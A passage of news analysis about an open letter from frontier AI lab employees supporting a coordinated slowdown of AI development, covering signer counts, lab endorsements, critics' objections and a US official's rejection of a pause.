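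Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* lists Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and senior researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta among the signers. An early count found 546 signers from Anthropic (about 10% of staff), 350 from OpenAI (about 3%) and 199 from Google (about 2%), based on staff numbers estimated from LinkedIn. The letter is therefore better evidence of strong support among senior researchers than among employees in general.

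The companies were already moving towards this position. On 4 June, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause. Altman told reporters that he had talked to White House officials about the need to slow development, and that OpenAI had helped with the letter's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

The signers recognised that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. But the letter proposes no way to deal with developers that stay outside an agreement, or with open-weight models that are already public. Mowshowitz noted that xAI was conspicuously missing from the signers' companies, and none of the prominent names he lists is from a Chinese lab. OpenAI's endorsement comes closest to addressing the problem, by proposing to work with the open-source community as well as other labs. Mowshowitz's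 article also includes the suggestion that the United States and China would be enough to begin with, because other countries would follow.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI, thought the letter was too soft. He doubted that better security or oversight could control AI that improves itself, and objected that "emerging risks" could mean anything from hacked companies to the end of humanity. Mowshowitz replied that the wording was deliberately vague so that people who disagree about the danger could sign. The letter shows that many of them want the option of a slowdown, but they may not agree on when to use it.

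### The argument in September

In September, Pachocki went further than the letter, writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Axios also quoted Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member, who argued that technology companies often say one thing while their lobbyists do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. Audits would help companies check one another during a slowdown, so opposing them makes a coordinated slowdown harder.

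US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, adding that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead.

Bessent's argument applies to a pause that lasts longer than the American lead. It is weaker against a short pause like OpenAI's, since the company still retook the public lead.
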